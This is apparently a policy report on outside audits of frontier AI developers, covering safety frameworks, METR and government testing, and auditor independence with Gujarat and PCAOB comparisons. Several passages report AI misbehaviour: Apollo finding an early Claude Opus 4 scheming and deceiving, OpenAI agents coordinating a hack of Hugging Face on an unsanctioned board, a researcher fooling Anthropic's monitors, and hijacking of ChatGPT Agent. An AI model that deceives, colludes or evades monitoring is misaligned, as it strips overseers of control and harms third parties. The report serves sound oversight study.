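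Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint. The accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Customers could also mistake a favourable but narrow report for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the complaint is easy to verify from the accord's terms. One way to fill the gap would be to borrow criteria from elsewhere. Desai mentions a joint offering by a US accountants' association and the company AIUC, which combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security, with quarterly tests of AI agents.

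None of the four steps, as Mascellino describes them, requires the auditor's findings to be published; they go to the board committee. In Bovens's terms, the board is therefore the forum, and the public can only ask whether the committee met.

### Evaluators in Europe and proposals in California

The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing but no audit. A developer that follows the Code must have qualified, independent external evaluators test each model that poses systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it has looked early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

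These evaluators examine a model and are not required to check whether the company kept its promises. The Code leaves that to the developer, which must assess at least once a year, while the model is on the market, whether its framework is adequate and whether it has adhered to that framework. The AI Office can disagree with the developer's assessment and threaten fines.

California has no audit requirement for frontier developers. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly audits. Two other bills, both from 2025, focus more on auditors than on developers. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. In an early version, certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits. That protection would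 encourage developers to seek outside checks voluntarily, but it would also encourage them to look for the organisation with the easiest requirements.

### From "complied" to "safe"

An audit can correctly find that a company followed its framework even if its models are unsafe, because the framework's rules may be too weak. If the framework requires only a review, the company would comply even if the committee in the earlier example met before every release, read the results of the biological tests and approved the model whatever they showed.

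Compliance audits can also make a developer that tests more look worse than one that tests less. One developer might promise to have outside experts attack its safeguards for a month before each release, and once manage only three weeks. Another might promise to "consider appropriate testing" and do two days of it. Only the first would have a deviation in its audit report.

This matters more because demanding rules are harder to keep, so companies with strong frameworks may be less likely to follow them. Suppose that 50 developers have strong frameworks and 60% of them comply, while 50 have weak frameworks and 90% comply. An auditor who makes no mistakes will clear 30 developers with strong frameworks and 45 with weak ones. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a given developer has a strong framework from 50% to 40%.

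The audit still raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a developer both has strong rules and follows them, from 30% to 40%. This gain is modest, and better auditing cannot increase it because the auditor is already perfect. The reader would learn much more by reading the frameworks.

The figures are invented, but once a broken promise can lead to a fine, a company's lawyers do have good reason to recommend promising less. The company can avoid disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex by writing clearer rules, but it is cheaper to write rules that nobody could break.

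### How frameworks have changed

Developers have changed their frameworks in ways that make them easier to comply with. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, saying it would handle persuasion through its other policies. Weaker safeguards that an auditor would have had to report as a violation before the revision may now count as an authorised adjustment.

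Anthropic made a smaller change in May 2025, about a week before it first activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. The change may have been sensible, since it is very hard for a company to defend against its own skilled employees. But an audit a month later would have used the narrower standard, and someone who read only the result would not have known about the old one.

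The largest change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing training or holding back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The third version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the stricter measures in the second group. It also describes many of Anthropic's own plans as public goals rather than firm commitments, and the company will grade its own progress toward them.

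Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would provide clear evidence of danger and persuade others to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation. And some safeguards it had planned for more capable models, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help. Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company unilaterally while its competitors raced ahead.

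These reasons are serious, because a pause by one developer may do little for safety if the others continue, and a promise that the company would abandon under pressure never offered much assurance. The new version also added duties, including regular risk reports and outside review of some of them, so in some respects outsiders now have more to examine. The review requirement led to several of the METR reviews described above.

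But the argument about competitors concerns whether Anthropic is acting reasonably, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic may be behaving as well as any company could in its position while the risk is still too high, and a compliance audit cannot reveal that. The auditor's hardest question under the old policy would have been whether Anthropic held back a model when its safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, the auditor will more often check whether a report came out on time and whether the company graded itself honestly.

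### Three possible remedies

Legislators could stop frameworks from becoming empty by setting minimum requirements. Illinois requires frameworks to cover ten topics, but a company can cover a topic by describing almost any approach to it. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and requiring a review of them every year. How much this helps depends on how specific the requirements are. Requiring each threshold to name a test, a score and the action that follows would give the auditor something to check, whereas only requiring frameworks to "address thresholds" would change nothing. Even with specific requirements, companies might treat the minimum as all they need to do, or the rules might keep requiring a test after it has stopped being useful.

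A second remedy is to make companies explain their changes. Both the Illinois act and the U.S. House of Representatives bill require a developer to publish a justification within 30 days after a material change. This would have made little difference to Anthropic's third version, which the company explained voluntarily. It would help more with small changes that attract no attention. But the developer can publish the explanation after the change has taken effect, and the auditor need only confirm that the explanation exists, so even a weak reason satisfies the requirement.

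With little extra work, auditors could make these explanations more useful by stating which version of the framework they applied, listing every commitment the company had removed or loosened since the last audit, and giving the number of commitments that were specific enough to test. "The company kept 17 of 18 testable commitments, and 12 others were too vague to test" is far more informative than "the company substantially complied". The federal bill has a similar but smaller requirement that the developer's response to each adequacy assessment include a copy of the framework that applied during the period.

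The remaining remedy is for auditors to assess directly whether a company's framework is adequate, as they would under the bill's upper tier. A company could not gain from a weak framework, because auditors would report the weakness as a finding. In principle, this fully answers the objection to compliance audits, but it requires somebody to decide what is good enough.

### Why adequacy is harder to judge

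A compliance auditor compares a set of facts with a text, while an adequacy assessor needs a standard for acceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Nobody knows the numbers this calculation requires. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that the model's expected benefits are $2 billion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model fails. Well-informed people could hold either estimate for a frontier model, and an assessor would have trouble showing that one of them was wrong.

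The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, so it might allow a model that enriches its users to endanger people who never use it. It permits more danger from a more useful model, and it seems to let a company omit a cheap safeguard if the model's benefits already outweigh the risk without it. British workplace safety law, by contrast, requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. An assessor applying that standard could fail a developer that would pass under the bill.

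Experience will not settle these questions soon. An assessor can learn from the accident rate in industries with frequent accidents, but catastrophes as the bill defines them are rare, so a good record over a short time is weak evidence. If 30 models were each used for a year without a catastrophe, we could rule out a yearly risk above roughly 10% per model, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

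The bill lets each IVO propose its own tests and methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. This leaves room for better methods to emerge, but different assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so a favourable assessment from one may not be equivalent to one from another. The Under Secretary could ask for a second assessment to check the first, which would at least show how often assessors disagree.

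Assessors can simplify the task by answering narrower questions. They can check whether a company's evidence supports its own conclusion, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey. They can hire experts to try to get around a particular safeguard and report how long it took. They can also check whether the framework covers a threat that other developers take seriously. Assessors can use any of these checks to show that a framework is inadequate without estimating the total risk. Showing that a framework is adequate is harder, because they must also be confident that no important threat is missing.

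The bill would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives assessors a reason to be careful, and perhaps to recommend more than necessary. But the Under Secretary would often struggle to prove the failure. If an IVO approves a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, 99 times out of 100 no catastrophe occurs and the approval looks sound.

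## What outside checks have AI developers accepted so far?

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to admit an auditor, so the companies have mostly chosen which outsiders to let in and on what terms. Most often, they let a government institute or a nonprofit test a new model before release. Since 2025 Anthropic has also let METR review the reasoning in its risk reports, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work in their offices. Several developers also hold certificates for how they manage AI or protect data.

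### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024 they published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For later models, the public has often learned the results only from the developer's own model report.

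OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 has one of the more informative descriptions of outside testing. AISI had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, a version of the model without some of its usual refusals, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. AISI found several ways to make the model answer dangerous questions. OpenAI's monitor flagged the answers from all but one attack, which got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI said it was fixing that flaw, and that anyone developing such an attack would have set off enough warnings to lose their account. OpenAI wrote the report itself, so readers don't know whether AISI would have described the problem so mildly.

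In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a technique for hijacking the agent, CAISI could take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed both flaws within one business day.

The repairs were probably quick in part because a working attack is harder to dispute than an opinion about a company's safety culture. Neither test was meant to establish whether OpenAI had followed its own Preparedness Framework.

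### METR and Apollo Research

Private testers have less legal standing than government institutes, but they sometimes reach blunter conclusions. In spring 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. The evidence for this came mainly from Anthropic's own tests.

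METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.2 also involved an early version. Anthropic gave METR access through an API, filled in a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher. METR recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. It considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. Testing this early gives a developer time to act on the results, but readers must trust that the released version behaves like the one METR tested.

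In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the four companies could escape their developers' control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it.

METR's (2026) progress report for June describes a more unusual test, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same without being caught. These findings are more useful to Anthropic than a pass or a fail because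 they show what its monitoring depends on.

### A risk report and its reviewer

When METR reviews a risk report, it looks for weaknesses in the company's argument. This requires less access than assessing the risk from scratch, but METR starts from evidence the company has selected.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes one such review in detail. METR started on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic gave a small team a confidential supplement to its February report. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from the staff survey that METR later criticised. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April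 27.

Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests. One question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even 16 such answers would be consistent with a chance of either 1% or 45%.

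Five of the 16 employees at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But it privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected to the survey's wording, which said that Anthropic would use the answers to rule a danger level in or out and referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

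METR also criticised Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. It pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments and analysing the results, even if people still chose the direction.

METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. Recording only that an independent reviewer agreed with Anthropic would leave out the reviewer's criticism of the evidence.

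METR expected Anthropic to disclose that one employee in the survey had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections make the account of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence. METR also advised surveying more people and offering an answer such as "less than 1%", which could help only with later reports.

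### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much deeper access later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees was at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

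METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

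METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

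A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers, so the committee could not see it either. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but named no change Anthropic had made in response to them.

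The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

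METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date it applied to, and a delay that long limits how useful an early warning is to outsiders.

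METR's review of another section of the same report was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, because a reviewer who sees less confidential information has less to disclose.

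The office arrangement has since become more formal. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

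### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate its agents' hack of Hugging Face, but on narrower terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered June 26 to July 13. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but invited them back twice after the first data proved insufficient, and they spent six days there in all.

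They found that the agents had coordinated the hack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. But they could not question the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also had too little time to read all the agents' transcripts, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse them. In one case, the analysis failed to point out that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. One of the models they used had played a minor part in the hack.

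OpenAI published its own findings on August 26, the same day as the outside investigation's, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards. The outside investigation gave the public a second account to compare with OpenAI's, but its fixed questions did not cover how and why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

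The terms of these engagements differ considerably, even though METR staff took part in all of them:

| What the outsiders examined | Main access | The developer's power over the text | What the developer did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research | Confidential supplement and answers from staff | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | API, questionnaire and an interview | Review and editing | METR signed off on the final text |
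| Anthropic's August 2026 case on misalignment | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks | Redaction | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| The Hugging Face hack | Six days at OpenAI | Redaction | No important redactions beyond those the investigators noted |

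### What ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 certify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, train staff, audit itself and correct failures. It must also compare its practices with a list of 38 controls and justify leaving any out. A certification body reads the organisation's documents, then uses interviews and records to check that the organisation follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check every year.

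Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the ISO 42001 certificate for AI management systems. Schellman, whose chief executive later complained that the White House accord was vague, issued the certificate. The cloud businesses of Amazon and Google have also earned it.

The certificate attests that a company has a working management system, not that any particular model is safe. Suppose a company requires a committee to rate each model's biological risk from 1 to 5 and to order extra safeguards for any model rated above 3. The certifier can check that the committee met, recorded a rating and ordered the safeguards when necessary. But the certifier doesn't test the model, and the standard doesn't define what level of ability is too dangerous. If the committee followed its procedure but mistakenly rated a dangerous model 2, the company could keep its certificate. The company also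 chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so unreleased models may not be included.

SOC 2 audits are even less relevant to whether a model is dangerous. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. For a Type 1 report, the firm evaluates the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The report could help a customer decide whether to trust the company with its data. It could also cover protection against theft of model weights, if the relevant systems are in scope. Companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

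Both schemes have features that METR's reviews lack, including published criteria, formally qualified assessors and a regular schedule. They show that outsiders can examine a technology company repeatedly without leaking its secrets. But it is much easier to write criteria for who may open a database than for when a model is too dangerous to release.

### When the industry thinks outside checks are appropriate

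The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Assessors can confirm that the developer did its own tests properly, test the same safety claims by different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold of dangerous capability, or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. Outside assessment can also help in specialised or classified fields where the developer lacks the necessary data. For models far from any threshold, the Forum thinks a limited check of the developer's work may be enough. It leaves developers to choose when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what is most likely to produce useful results.

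This flexibility makes practical sense because few organisations can do outside testing, and spending their time on a minor update would be wasteful. But the developer learns how close a model is to a threshold mainly from its own tests. If those tests underrate the model, the developer will conclude that a light check is enough when a thorough outside test would be most useful.

Brundage and colleagues object that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The contracts are usually tailor-made, and the public rarely sees their terms. The cases above support this objection. OpenAI agreed to only seven questions about the hack, and Anthropic held a veto over two reviews of its risk reports. The Forum advises that reviews of test methods are most valuable early on, when a developer can still improve the tests,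 but METR saw the staff survey only after Anthropic had used the answers.

Who asks for a review also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board and can request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report when it came out. METR reviewed parts of that report, but under agreements with the company. Anthropic's managers would have found it harder to narrow or delay a review requested by the trust.

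Developers have given up some control over what outside evaluators publish. METR wrote in the spring that it wanted to limit Anthropic's power over its texts to redaction, and the terms it published for the November assessment mention redaction but no veto. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also promised not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the company kept this promise unless the evaluator could describe each redaction well enough to show why it mattered.

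### The missing parts of a full audit

None of these engagements tested a company against the whole of its safety framework. METR came closest when it considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed one threshold, but it did not check whether the company had taken every promised step at each release.

The outsiders also depended on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI could have declined to invite the investigators back after two days, leaving them to publish only what they had by then. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that current practice reached AAL-1 at most, the lowest of their assurance levels. METR's later work at Anthropic examined one question in more depth, but it lasted eleven weeks and falls short of AAL-2, which requires several months and a company-wide view. No developer is publicly known to have undergone an audit at either of the two highest levels.

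Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company expects such evaluators to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, which would amount to a compliance audit if they checked the commitments one by one. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to people matters most, because an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none. Until such standards exist, the auditors that six companies have promised to hire by December 31 will have to negotiate with each client over which records they read and whom they interview.

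## Can an auditor paid by the developer be independent?

The six companies that promised the White House an external auditor by December 31 will each choose their auditor, agree on a fee and decide whether to rehire it. Most audits in other industries work this way too. The auditor can still be honest, but it may lose business as a result.

### How the conflict arises

A client that can choose among auditors has a reason to pick one likely to report favourably. The client also pays, so the auditor loses income if an unhappy client goes elsewhere. Leniency also saves effort, since an auditor who already knows the report's conclusion can skip much of the work.

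Clients' freedom to switch auditors can weaken audits even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose two auditors each have 50 clients, including 15 that have broken a promise. The strict auditor catches 12 of its violators (80%), and the lenient one catches three (20%). If two-thirds of the clients caught switch to the other auditor, the strict auditor loses eight clients and gains two. It then has 44 clients, including nine violators, while the lenient auditor has 56, including 21 violators. If the same clients break their promises again the next year, the two auditors will together catch 38% of violations, down from 50%, even though neither has lowered its standards.

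In practice, the strict auditor would also be tempted to become more lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that such a bias can be unconscious.

An auditor that works for free can still depend on the developer. METR took no payment for its work at Anthropic, but it needs access to future models, which developers grant voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may soften their conclusions to keep that access. A legal requirement to be audited helps somewhat, because the developer can then replace its auditor but cannot go without one.

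### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, to test what happens when clients lose control over their auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

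The scheme already had some safeguards that people now recommend for AI. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator and could lose it for false reports. They also could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

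The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants, chosen at random, in the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
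- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check plants in the old system, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. At these plants, auditors reported 7% of readings for particulates (a form of air pollution) above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

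| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The new system therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

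About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Part of this difference is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

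The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the excess was less than half the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but no randomly chosen group received the other changes without it. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take higher fees without reporting more accurately if nobody checked their work, and even with back-checks, they would still gain from a reputation for leniency as long as plants chose their auditors.

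### What carries over to frontier AI

The Gujarat results suggest that certificates and rotation can't be relied on to keep auditors independent while the client still chooses and pays them. The remedy used in Gujarat is harder to apply to frontier AI, because there are very few clients and auditors.

Random assignment works best when a client cannot predict which auditor it will get. A developer that knew it would get one of three qualified auditors could try to stay on good terms with all of them. An auditor also needs months to learn how an AI company works, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such complex settings.

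Back-checks would also need a different design. If an inspector repeated each of six audits with a probability of 20%, there would be a 26% chance (0.8^6) of repeating none of them in a given year. The inspector would do better to recheck a random part of every audit, such as a few tests or the dates of some release decisions.

These are also the parts of an AI audit that most resemble a pollution reading, because a second auditor can check whether the first was right. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a deviation is material or a safeguard is adequate, because these are judgments. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with a second auditor on such questions would encourage them to guess what the second auditor will say.

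A more concentrated audit market might be one difference in AI's favour. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in such a market have more reason to protect their reputations, even when clients hire them. But they add that recent American history shows that concern for reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

### What changed after Enron

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after misleading investors about its finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. According to a McGraw Hill textbook, many people believed that the high consulting fees had led the auditors to overlook Enron's dubious accounting.

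Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors of public companies, inspect their work and discipline them. Auditors may no longer sell bookkeeping and certain other services to companies they audit. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand it over after five years. A firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or head of finance worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts the auditor examines, now hires the auditor.

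Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the SEC, the securities regulator, supported forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress only ordered a study of the idea. The American reform left the conflict of interest in place and relied on inspectors to limit its effects.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures for the six largest firms:

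| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The improvement follows several worse years. The combined rate for the Big Four rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Other parts of the market do much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

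Inspectors mostly select risky audits, so these rates do not describe a typical one. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. All eight deficient audits were among the 48. A deficiency also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which presents the profession's view, notes that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a correction of the accounts. But inspectors see the auditor's files and not the company's books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts were right.

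KPMG also told the inspectors about 19 cases in one year in which it or its staff may have broken the independence rules. Seven involved investments in companies that KPMG audited. The firm concluded that none of the 19 had impaired its objectivity. The cases affected only about 2% of its clients, but they occurred more than 20 years after Sarbanes–Oxley, at a firm that has a compliance department and is subject to inspection.

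The inspector can come under pressure too. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer doubts the latest results. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, while the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut the PCAOB's budget and made it reduce its staff. Firms can contest draft findings in private, and Kramer suspects that the board removed some at their request. As evidence, he cites the dates of the four reports, which were up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date the year before.

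Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The public cannot settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. An inspectorate for AI auditors would be easier to trust if it had to publish how many draft findings it dropped and why.

### Safeguards for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose most of the safeguards that financial auditing uses, and some that it lacks. Each deals with a different part of the conflict:

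| Safeguard | What it would achieve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning shares in the client | Auditors could not profit from a rise in the client's value | They would still want the client to hire them again |
| Fee that does not depend on the result | No direct reward for a clean report | Future fees and access could still depend on it |
| Limits on consulting and on income from one client | Losing a client would cost less | The client would still choose |
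| Cooling-off periods | Fewer people would audit recent colleagues or a prospective employer | Fewer experts would be available |
| Licensing or accreditation | Someone could exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors | Clients could pick the most lenient auditor with a licence |
| Pooled funding | The client would not control the fee | The client might still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by a public body | Clients could not shop for an auditor | The public body could be biased |
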